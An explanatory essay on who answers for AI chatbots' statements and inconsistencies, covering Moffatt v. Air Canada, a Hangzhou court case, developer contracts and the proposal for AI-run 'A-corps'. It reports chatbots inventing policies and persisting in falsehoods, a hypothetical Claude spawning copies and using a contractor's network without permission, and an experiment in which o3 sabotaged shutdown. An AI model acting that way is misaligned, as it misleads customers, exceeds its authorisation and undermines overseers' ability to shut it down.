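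In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) asks what people recognise when they find an unfamiliar reply typical of Claude. He compares this to hearing David Gilmour's style in a solo for the first time. If people could still pick out Claude's replies after testers had removed the brand name and familiar catchphrases, Loi argues, the best explanation might be a real character, meaning a stable set of tendencies in what the model notices and how it responds. He proposes a way to test this but doesn't claim that anyone has done so.

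Loi thinks that even if the character is real, its existence doesn't settle which entity has it. Another model, or a person writing a good parody, could reproduce Claude's manner, and a single conversation could continue after that manner has gone. Beckmann and Butlin's personas raise a related question about where one mind ends, but Loi leaves open whether any lasting individual has the character.

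People care about a model's character. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, then brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred its conversational style and warmth. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI said the feedback had shaped its later models, which let users pick a base style such as "Friendly". Loi takes the episode as a sign, though not proof, that users can lose something real when a character disappears, whether or not any individual has ceased to exist.

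A contract holder has a different interest. The two versions of the shop's assistant could be equally warm and recognisable while one prices E at 25% and the other at 50%. The familiar manner might mislead a customer into expecting the same prices. A blunt new version that honoured every open contract would serve the contract holder better.

Records matter more, but the developer and the shop keep different ones. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and it interviews models about their preferences before retiring them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models. The kettle shop's list of open contracts is in the shop's own files, not in the stored weights or the interview, so the new version can act on it only if the shop supplies it.

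With those files, the lineage can pass the tests drawn from the political party, at least for its open contracts. The new version reads what the old one sold and takes it into account when pricing E, and the checkout carries out the result. Both versions trade with the shop's money, so the shop has good reason to demand this much consistency. It has no reason to require agreement on everything else, because one purpose of an update is to correct some of the old version's opinions.

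Obligations don't depend on the model's lineage. The shop sold the July contract through its assistant, so it owes the $100 after a recall even if no model has any memory of the sale. If the shop replaced Claude next week with a rival company's model, with a new name and a new manner, the customer could still claim the money in December.

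## An airline held to what its chatbot said

Air Canada faced a claim much like the July contract holder's, from a passenger seeking a refund that its chatbot had told him he could get. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day he went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver. He asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the discounted fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision on the small claim he later brought in British Columbia, quotes the chatbot's answer that people who had already travelled could get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

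The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the same site with the opposite rule, that the policy did not apply to requests made after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer. He paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for the discount on 17 November. An employee had told him by phone that the reduced fare was about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned applying afterwards.

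In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund.

### What the tribunal decided

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". This was Rivers's reading of a broader claim, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline. The chatbot had no assets, so Moffatt could not have collected any money if it alone had been responsible.

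Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly told him something untrue or misleading, and caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on that information. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link. Rivers answered that it had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another.

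The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. Moffatt may have received $20 too little, because two of the additions used to calculate the damages are each off by $10. The fares and taxes listed in the decision differ by $670.88, not $650.88.

The chatbot's answer and the web page each made sense alone, but the airline published both and so contradicted itself. Rivers ordered the airline to pay because it had carelessly given false information, not because of the contradiction. If the web page had repeated the chatbot's mistake, the airline would have been consistent, and Moffatt's claim would have been at least as strong.

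His claim also depended on not having noticed the conflict. A customer who had read both pages and bought tickets to profit from the mismatch would struggle to argue that the chatbot had misled her. The bookie in a Dutch book argument knows all the prices before he trades, so this rule would give him little help.

The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology.

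### A promise of 100,000 yuan

A small-claims decision carries little authority elsewhere. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha note in *AI chatbots and corporate liability* that the decision does not bind South African courts and that South Africa had no reported case of its own. But they think its courts may well reason the same way.

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. As Sixth Tone reports, a man named Liang used an AI application in June 2025 to look up a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated that the campus was real. It later promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim, and the judgment became final because neither side appealed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

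The court held that an AI system's output could not be a binding offer because the system lacks the legal capacity to express an intention, City News Service reports. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that the developer had not authorised the system to make promises and Liang had not shown any concrete harm. The court treated the application as a service, so a user has to prove that the developer was at fault.

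Both decisions deny that the software is a legal person, but they draw opposite conclusions from that. Rivers attributed the chatbot's words to the airline because they could belong to nobody else, while the Hangzhou court held that the application's promise belonged to nobody. The facts explain much of the difference. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares and spent money because of the answer, whereas Liang asked a general-purpose application about somebody else's university and lost nothing he could prove. A false statement by the kettle shop about its own refunds would be much harder to excuse.

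Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* separates two questions that these cases can blur. A chatbot may have no authority to change a contract, so its promise does not bind the company, but the company may still owe money because the promise misled someone. How far a customer can reasonably rely on an answer depends partly on the company's choices, such as whether the chatbot sits behind a login and which account details it can see. On this view, customers have more reason to rely on a refund promise from an assistant that greets them by name and has their order open than on one from a general search box.

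Companies also settle such conflicts without a court. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, describes a dealer, BMW Toronto, whose chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for a car. Staff withdrew the offer and proposed $20,000, but the dealer later honoured the original figure, which cost it $7,162.79 more than the staff's proposal, and changed its practice. In April 2025, the software company Cursor's support bot invented a rule that limited each subscription to one device. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a co-founder announced on Reddit that no such rule existed. This mistake was easier to correct because the invented rule was worse for customers than the real one, so withdrawing it left Cursor with no costly promise to keep.

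### A $1,000 loss under two contracts

In these disputes, the customer dealt with the company whose name was on the service. That company may have rented its model from a developer, as the kettle shop does, and could try to recover the loss from the developer.

Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly tells a café owner that the warranty on a kettle covers commercial use. She buys several, they fail, and a court orders the shop to pay her $1,000. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 treat the shop's position similarly:

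| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for checking outputs | The shop | The shop |
| Promise that outputs are accurate | None | None |
| Outside claims the developer covers | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Outside claims the shop covers | Those about its inputs or data, or about forbidden uses | Those about its application or content, or about use in breach of the agreement |
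| Usual limit on what the developer owes | Fees from the past 12 months | Fees from the past 12 months |

The shop can't ask either developer to take over the café owner's claim, because a false statement about a warranty has nothing to do with intellectual property. It could try to show that the developer broke the contract, but neither contract promises accurate answers, so the shop would probably recover nothing. Even if it proved a breach, both contracts generally exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, and cap the rest. At $50 a month in fees, the cap is $600, so the shop would bear at least $400 of the loss and most likely all $1,000. OpenAI's agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but one wrong answer about a kettle is unlikely to prove either.

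Suing the developer directly might not change who pays in the end. Under OpenAI's agreement, the shop must cover OpenAI's liability for claims about the shop's own application, including reasonable lawyers' fees, so the shop would still pay the $1,000, plus costs. Anthropic's clause is narrower, and the shop and Anthropic could argue over whether it covers this claim.

OpenAI replaced the 2025 agreement with one dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms, quotes the same exclusion of indirect damages from the new agreement, and its machine-written summary gives the same 12-month limit. A large customer might negotiate better terms, and local law may override parts of either contract.

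The shop is no better off if it loses the money by trading. At $10 a round, customers could take $1,000 by repeating the recall trades a hundred times. No outsider would be suing, so the clauses about outside claims wouldn't apply, and the shop would again have to find a promise that the developer had broken.

Making the shop pay makes sense when the model lacked a fact that only the shop could supply. Anthropic can't know what a kettle warranty covers, and no developer could have known Air Canada's rule on late applications, unless the business provided that information. It is harder to defend making the shop pay for inconsistencies that come from the model's weights. The shop can't retrain a model that prices a recall differently after an update or quotes incompatible odds in separate sessions. The developer can, but it risks little beyond future fees. The 2025 agreement requires OpenAI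 to notify the customer if an update materially reduces what its services can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to give 30 days' notice and leave. The agreement doesn't provide compensation for contracts the shop sold under the old version.

Anthropic also requires businesses to warn their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. If the kettle shop shows such a warning, a court might find it less reasonable for the café owner to have believed the assistant. But she asked the shop's own support service, which is the natural place to check its warranty. The decision in *Moffatt* mentions no such warning, so it doesn't settle how much one would help the shop.

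### Records on both sides of a contract

The organisation together with its model looks like a strong candidate for the bearer, because the organisation can keep files, correct the model and pay its debts. But Air Canada did badly in November 2022 on the three tests drawn from the political party. It had recorded its policy on its web page, but the chatbot's answer did not follow it. The employees who handled Moffatt's request acted on the web page and set aside what the chatbot had told him. The evidence of the chatbot's answer was his own screenshot, and the decision does not show that the airline kept a copy.

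By February the airline had noted the error so that it could fix the chatbot. That would help later passengers but not Moffatt, who had already bought his tickets. An organisation that finds such a conflict has to decide what to say from now on and what to do for people who relied on the earlier answer. BMW Toronto eventually did both. Air Canada offered Moffatt a $200 goodwill coupon, which he said he had not accepted. But it would not honour the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal ordered it to pay.

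When the model belongs to another company, the shop's records do not automatically reach the people who can change it. Anthropic's terms bar the company from training models on content from its commercial services, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows such training only if the customer explicitly agrees. These rules protect the shop's business secrets, but under them a hundred bad sales in the shop's files will normally have no effect on the model's weights. The shop can send feedback, but the developer is free to ignore it.

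The kettle shop and its assistant together can therefore pass the tests if the shop saves its quotes, shows them to the model and has the checkout enforce them. The developer is the only party that can retrain the model, but including it would not create a group with a shared record and a common purpose, since the developer may also be serving the kettle maker. When the model is rented, it is better to expect consistency from the deployer and its model together, and to treat the developer as a supplier that owes the deployer whatever their contract requires.

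### Member, organ or tool

If the shop and its model form one bearer, the model's part in it still needs explaining. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares AI systems with organised groups such as companies. He argues that both involve non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world, and that both raise the question of whether humans are always responsible for what such agents do. He tentatively argues that an AI system, like a company, might qualify as a responsible agent under certain conditions. AI systems could have stronger moral status if they ever became conscious, which he considers very hypothetical.

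List compares AI systems to companies, but the kettle shop's assistant works inside a company. The assistant is more than a tool when it grants a $30 refund that no person has reviewed, whereas a till only processes refunds that a cashier has already approved. The shop makes no other decision about that customer, so the model's output is the shop's decision.

The assistant also seems to be less than a member of the shop. Pettit's treasurer chooses to act for the party and can resign, but the assistant did not choose to join the shop and can't leave it. "Organ" fits better, meaning a part through which the shop decides and acts. If a future system met List's conditions for responsibility, it might be more like a member, and people could then reasonably blame it as well as the shop. Philosophers have not settled this question. The programme of a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial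 Intelligence and Collective Agency*, opens with a talk by David Storrs-Fox titled "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?"

The choice of label affects where consistency matters. Members of a group may disagree, as A, B and C did about taxes, as long as the group reconciles their views before it acts. A shop could let two models reach different prices for the same coffee machine and have a manager choose one before anyone replies to the customer. If each model replies directly to customers, no one reconciles the prices first, and the shop has quoted both.

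Whether the chatbot was labelled a member, an organ or a tool would have made little difference to Moffatt. Companies are ordinarily liable for false statements by their employees and on their web pages, so he would have had a claim against the airline under any of these labels.

### Why paying is not enough

Paying did not by itself make the airline the bearer. Christensen's joint account also paid, though an account has no beliefs about the weather. Who pays can change while the conflicting statements stay the same. In May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched insurance against losses from AI errors, offered through a startup called Armilla. According to PYMNTS, the policies cover court claims by customers or others harmed by a faulty AI product. If such a policy had covered Moffatt's $650.88, the insurer would have paid without having said anything about bereavement fares.

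According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, he worries about cases in which nobody is responsible for an AI system's acts. He would therefore permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers made it moral or somebody agreed beforehand to take over the liability. The reply considers the demand for moral AI too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. Although an agreement to take over liability can settle who pays, the reply argues that it plausibly fills the gap in responsibility only by applying a responsibility that the group already has on independent grounds.

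One possible reason to hold Air Canada liable is that it could have corrected the chatbot before Moffatt used it. Rivers based the finding on the airline's failure to take reasonable care, not on its ability to pay $812.02. The power to make corrections distinguishes the airline from an insurer, but the airline may not have been the only party that had it. A contractor who maintained the site could have edited the web page, and whoever supplied the chatbot could have changed its answers.

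The airline could also have made either statement true. It could have kept the rule on the web page and fixed the chatbot, or accepted applications for 90 days and rewritten the page. A contractor can make two texts match, but only the airline can decide whether passengers get the discount. That authority is a better reason than payment to treat both statements as the airline's and to expect them to agree, because the airline has it before anyone loses money and cannot transfer it through insurance.

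This argument shows who ought to resolve a conflict, but not that the company must honour every sentence its model produces. The developer in Hangzhou could also have made its application's promise true by paying Liang 100,000 yuan. It would be odd to conclude that the developer had therefore made the promise itself, especially when it had never offered such compensation and Liang could show no loss.

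### When the inconsistent party profits

In a Dutch book, the agent with conflicting prices loses money. A company that makes conflicting statements can instead gain money if it uses one to make a sale and the other to decide what it owes the customer. Air Canada sold Moffatt two tickets after telling him he could claim a discount later, then refused the discount under a rule that barred later claims. He bore the cost of this inconsistency for 15 months.

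He got the money back because he pursued a few hundred dollars through emails, a refund form and a tribunal. Many people would have given up. Suppose the chatbot had misled ten passengers in the same way and only one had gone to the tribunal. Refunding all ten would have cost the airline $6,508.80. Paying only the one who sued would have cost $812.02, which is $5,696.78 less, ignoring staff time and bad publicity. A company in that position has little financial reason to look for contradictions in what it tells customers, even though it is the one that can remove them.

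Easier access to staff would help some of these customers. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back. But the person who answers may still take the company's side, as Air Canada's employees did.

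Customers may also pay for the mistakes of software that acts for them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for transactions its agents make for them, and require users to give the agents suitable instructions and watch their accounts. Suppose a man tells his agent on Monday never to spend more than $100 on a coffee machine, and on Wednesday it buys one from the kettle shop for $1,100. The shop has done nothing wrong and may refuse to take the machine back. OpenAI's terms for individual users, as summarised in ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, limit its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the past 12 months, whichever is more. If the man uses a free account and the limit holds where he lives, he could recover at most $100 of the extra $1,000 from OpenAI, and only if he could show that OpenAI was liable.

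## A proposal to give AI-run companies their own assets

Jake Moffatt could collect his refund because the airline behind the chatbot had money. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose giving AI systems assets that a court could take directly. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

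The article opens with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude, an AI assistant, speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a rival company's model, and sends out cheap agents to inspect nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The agents sent to the routers no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy of Claude that approved the routing. Assigning blame first requires working out how many agents were involved and which of them did it.

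When an A-corp is created, an AI system would receive a private cryptographic key. Only actions signed with that key, or with a more limited token issued under it, would count as the A-corp's. One copy of Claude might get a token to inspect settings, and another a token to spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses could check each signature against a public registry. The A-corp couldn't escape a debt by blaming one of its agents, because the law wouldn't recognise them as separate from the A-corp.

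A $100 limit would stop an agent from spending $1,100 on a coffee machine, but not from making the recall trades in the kettle shop, because buying a ticket for $60 and selling it for $40 are both within the limit. Someone would have to compare the two trades to see the conflict.

### Two kinds of identity

Arbel and colleagues want A-corps to solve two problems. One is "thin" identity, which means tying each action of an AI system to a human who may have to answer for it. A-corps would do this by disclosing their owners and publicly recording any change of ownership. Without such a record, responsibility can be hard to trace. Pearson notes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that even if investigators identify a model's original creator, somebody else may have retrained it or merged it with another model.

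"Thick" identity means sorting AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that can change its behaviour. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs this because owners can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. They compare an AI agent to a shop employee who commits a murder the employer could not have predicted. The employee can prevent the crime by not committing it, so the law needs a way to deter the employee as well as the employer.

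They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to punish both. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, so it can't determine the number of agents by counting bodies.

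Counting models or conversations has the same weakness. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues say this suggests that some models extend their self-interest to their copies, but it may show only that models react strongly to wording.

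### How property is supposed to produce stable goals

Although Goldstein has elsewhere favoured the single conversation, the A-corp proposal avoids choosing between conversations, models and groups of agents. It relies on the following steps:

1. An AI system with a goal needs resources, above all computing power, because it can't run without it.
2. The A-corp owns those resources, and the system that holds its key controls them.
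3. If the keyholder gives broad powers to a system with different goals, that system may spend everything, and the keyholder has no legal remedy.
4. The keyholder therefore shares broad powers only with systems it is confident have the same goals, and gives others narrow powers that it can withdraw.
5. A-corps that choose badly run out of money and can no longer pay for computing power. The survivors are those whose decisions serve a coherent set of goals.

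Suppose one copy of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and holds the key. Another copy, which has to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for access. The first copy can let the second compare the prices of cars to the airport, and give it more powers if it proves reliable, without a court having to decide whether the two copies are one agent or two.

This requires AI systems to have goals that outlast a single task, to recognise that losing money now will make those goals harder to reach, and to act on that. A system that only has to sell one coffee machine this afternoon may have no use for the company's money tomorrow. The systems must also be able to judge which others share their goals, although the last step allows for mistakes. They don't need to be conscious or to fear bankruptcy.

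The evidence for these assumptions is mixed. Claudius, the AI that ran a shop in Anthropic's office, sold metal cubes at a loss despite a warning about bankruptcy in its prompt. The shop did better with newer models and tools. Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties, but a model that responds to a penalty described in its instructions may still ignore one that might come months later.

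### Twenty losses of $500

Suppose an A-corp runs the kettle shop with $10,000 from its owner and no debts. A trader finds a conflict in the shop's prices and takes $500 from the A-corp each time he exploits it. The money comes from the A-corp's account, but the owner's stake shrinks by the same amount, so the owner bears the loss. After twenty rounds the account is empty. Limited liability protects the owner's other property, so if the trader wins a twenty-first round on credit, the A-corp can't pay and the trader gets nothing for that round.

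The result changes if the A-corp owes a supplier $3,000 for kettles. After fourteen rounds it has $3,000 left, just enough to pay the supplier, so the owner's stake is worth nothing. In the next six rounds the A-corp loses money that should have gone to the supplier, even though the supplier did not quote the inconsistent prices.

Customers can also go unpaid. Suppose the A-corp's assistant misleads thirty customers about refunds, as Air Canada's chatbot misled Moffatt, and each wins a $500 claim, for a total of $15,000.

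| Arrangement | Owner loses | Insurer pays | Customers go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in the company | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| $1,000 in the company | $1,000 | $0 | $14,000 |
| Minimum capital of $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $10,000 and insurance for the next $5,000 | $10,000 plus the premium | $5,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 and full liability for a wealthy owner | $15,000 | $0 | $0 |

In the first arrangement, if the company pays claims as they arrive, the first twenty customers get their full claims and the other ten get nothing. If a court divides the money equally, each of the thirty gets $333.33.

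A higher minimum capital requirement only delays when the money runs out. With $15,000, the company can pay thirty claims but not a thirty-first. Insurance has an effect before anything goes wrong, because the insurer has to set a premium. If there is a 10% chance that all thirty claims arrive, and otherwise the company's own money is enough, the insurer expects to pay $500 and must charge at least that. An A-corp that can show its answers are consistent might pay a lower premium. However, a policy that covers court claims probably wouldn't cover losing trades.

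Making the owner fully liable helps only if the owner has enough money. An owner with just $3,000 outside the company would still leave the customers $2,000 short. Full liability would also discourage owners from letting AI systems run their companies. The Future of Life Institute notes that investors with unlimited liability were unlikely to put money into a company unless they had a great deal of control over it. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

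### Learning from losses or going out of business

A $500 loss can make an A-corp more consistent only if something in the company notices the loss, finds the conflicting prices and can change them. The keyholder can't retrain a rented model, but it can save earlier quotes, set a fixed price, or pay for a second model to check trades. These changes could make the company consistent even though its model would still give conflicting prices on its own.

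Agents that share the same goals can still act inconsistently and lose money. Christensen and his wife both wanted their joint account to grow, but they lost a dollar because they disagreed about the rain. Copies of one model could all want the kettle shop to make a profit, yet quote different prices because customers phrase their questions differently. A keyholder that screened the copies for their goals would approve all of them. Arbel and colleagues define thick identity in terms of coherent goals, so an A-corp could have a thick identity and still be open to a Dutch book.

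Competition would remove these companies only if their losses were large enough. Suppose the kettle shop makes $600 a week from ordinary sales and loses $500 a week to the trader. Its assets still grow by $100 a week, so it never fails. If it makes only $400 from ordinary sales, its assets shrink by $100 a week and its $10,000 runs out after 100 weeks. A rival with the same sales and consistent prices could drive the shop out sooner by charging less.

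Competition can also favour less honest companies. An A-corp that refuses refunds it has promised, as Air Canada did, may outlast a more honest rival unless enough customers sue or warn others.

Even when inconsistent companies fail, their replacements may be no better. If fifty A-corps with $10,000 each run on the same exploitable model and all fail, they lose $500,000, and if their owners start fifty more with the same model and safeguards, those will lose another $500,000. Arbel and colleagues expect developers to learn from such failures and build better models, and users to learn which models run companies well. Developers would then lose sales when their models quoted conflicting prices, which would give them a stronger reason to fix the problem than their current contracts do. But this works only if owners can tell that the model caused the failure.

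### Thin capital, new companies and absent money

An owner could put very little money into an A-corp and leave its victims to bear most of the losses. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable if a company has too little capital, mixes its money with theirs or serves as a cover for fraud. But courts don't always do so. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which the article cites, a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man said to own shares in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable.

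Owners could also keep replacing their A-corps. Arbel and colleagues answer that each new one would cost money to register and fund, and that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. AT&T is a poor comparison for an unknown company that doesn't depend on its reputation. Suppose a new A-corp costs $200 to register and needs $1,000 in capital. If it takes $3,000 from misled customers and pays it to its owner before they sue, the owner gains $1,800 after losing the $1,200 put into the company. Courts can reverse payments made to avoid creditors, but somebody has to bring the case. Public ownership records would help, because a customer could see that an A-corp's owner had already owned five that failed.

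The owner's control over the money also weakens the A-corp's incentives. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner whose goals differ from the AI system's might take all the assets and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead let its AI system spend some of the money on the system's own goals, as a kind of salary. An owner could also weaken the incentives by refilling the account after every loss.

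An A-corp with $10,000 also has little reason to prevent a much larger harm. Suppose its product has a 2% chance of causing $1 million in damage, and a $5,000 safety check would remove the risk. The check is worth paying for because it prevents an average of $20,000 in damage. But the A-corp can lose only $10,000, so its own expected loss is $200 and it saves money by skipping the check. The article says it will discuss catastrophic one-off harms and criminals who switch identities, but its chapter on objections has no section on either.

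Some scholars would not allow such companies. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argues that legal entities without human controllers would greatly increase the threat from AI. According to Arbel and colleagues, he wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because he thinks such businesses would be useful mostly for crime, and he expects them to register wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could require registration for access to large markets and computing power, and that a ban would give up a useful way of governing AI systems.

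In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for this purpose. She writes that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned and replaced under the law. An A-corp would have a human owner, but the owner might not know why the A-corp priced a ticket at $60 on Monday and $40 on Wednesday.

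### Argentina's automated companies

At the end of May 2026, Argentina's government sent the Senate a bill to reform company law and recognise "automated companies". The bill defines these as companies that operate through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and need no human staff for their ordinary business, as quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*. Each company would be liable with its own assets for damage its AI agents cause. An official quoted in elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* gave the example of a news-writing algorithm that a newspaper could hire as a company.

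Argentina's deregulation ministry told La Nación, in *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina*, that an AI agent taking real risks needs its own assets and limited liability. The case for A-corps is similar, but their proponents think the Argentine bill omits the most important parts. The bill would require an automated company to declare its automation in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls this naming rule "A label, not a leash". The bill has no registry of digital keys and doesn't require companies to disclose their owners, so a victim might be unable to discover which company's agent caused the harm.

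The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues answer that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least provide a legal way to identify them and reach their assets.

Critics in Argentina have also focused on who would be responsible. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* reports that experts warned of "artificial impunity". According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said in August that her bloc would seek to require automated companies to have humans who are responsible. The bill was still under debate and could change.

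The effect of Bullrich's amendment would depend on what "responsible" meant. If the thirty misled customers could make the responsible person pay, they might recover the missing $5,000. If the person only had to be identifiable, the customers would know whom to complain to but would still be missing the $5,000.
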